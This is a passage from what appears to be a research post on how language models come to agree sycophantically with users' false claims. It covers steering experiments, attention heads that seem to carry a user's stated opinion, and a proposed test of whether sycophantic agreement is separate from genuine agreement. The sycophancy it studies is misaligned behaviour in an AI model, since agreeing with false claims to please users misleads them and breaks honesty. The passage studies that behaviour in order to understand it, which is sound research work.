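The main experiment is much weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If a single mechanism controlled all agreement, turning it up would therefore increase agreement only with false claims, and turning it down would reduce agreement almost only with true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues found this same pattern. They report that the separation also held on harder benchmarks, which is better evidence if the model's agreement rates there start away from 0% and 100%.

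Sycophantic agreement may itself involve several steps. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found early attention heads that seem to carry the user's stated opinion. The effects of these heads correlated only weakly (0.26) with their effects when the researchers swapped the answer labels, which suggests that registering an opinion is partly separate from retrieving an answer. Removing a small set of these heads substantially reduced sycophantic agreement in some models, but in Gemma-2-9B-it, which Jain and colleagues used, the signal was spread over more heads.

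A direct test of whether the two kinds of agreement are separable would take a model that accepts some false claims and steer it against sycophantic agreement. If the model then rejected those claims but still accepted the true ones, a single mechanism for all agreement could not easily explain the result.
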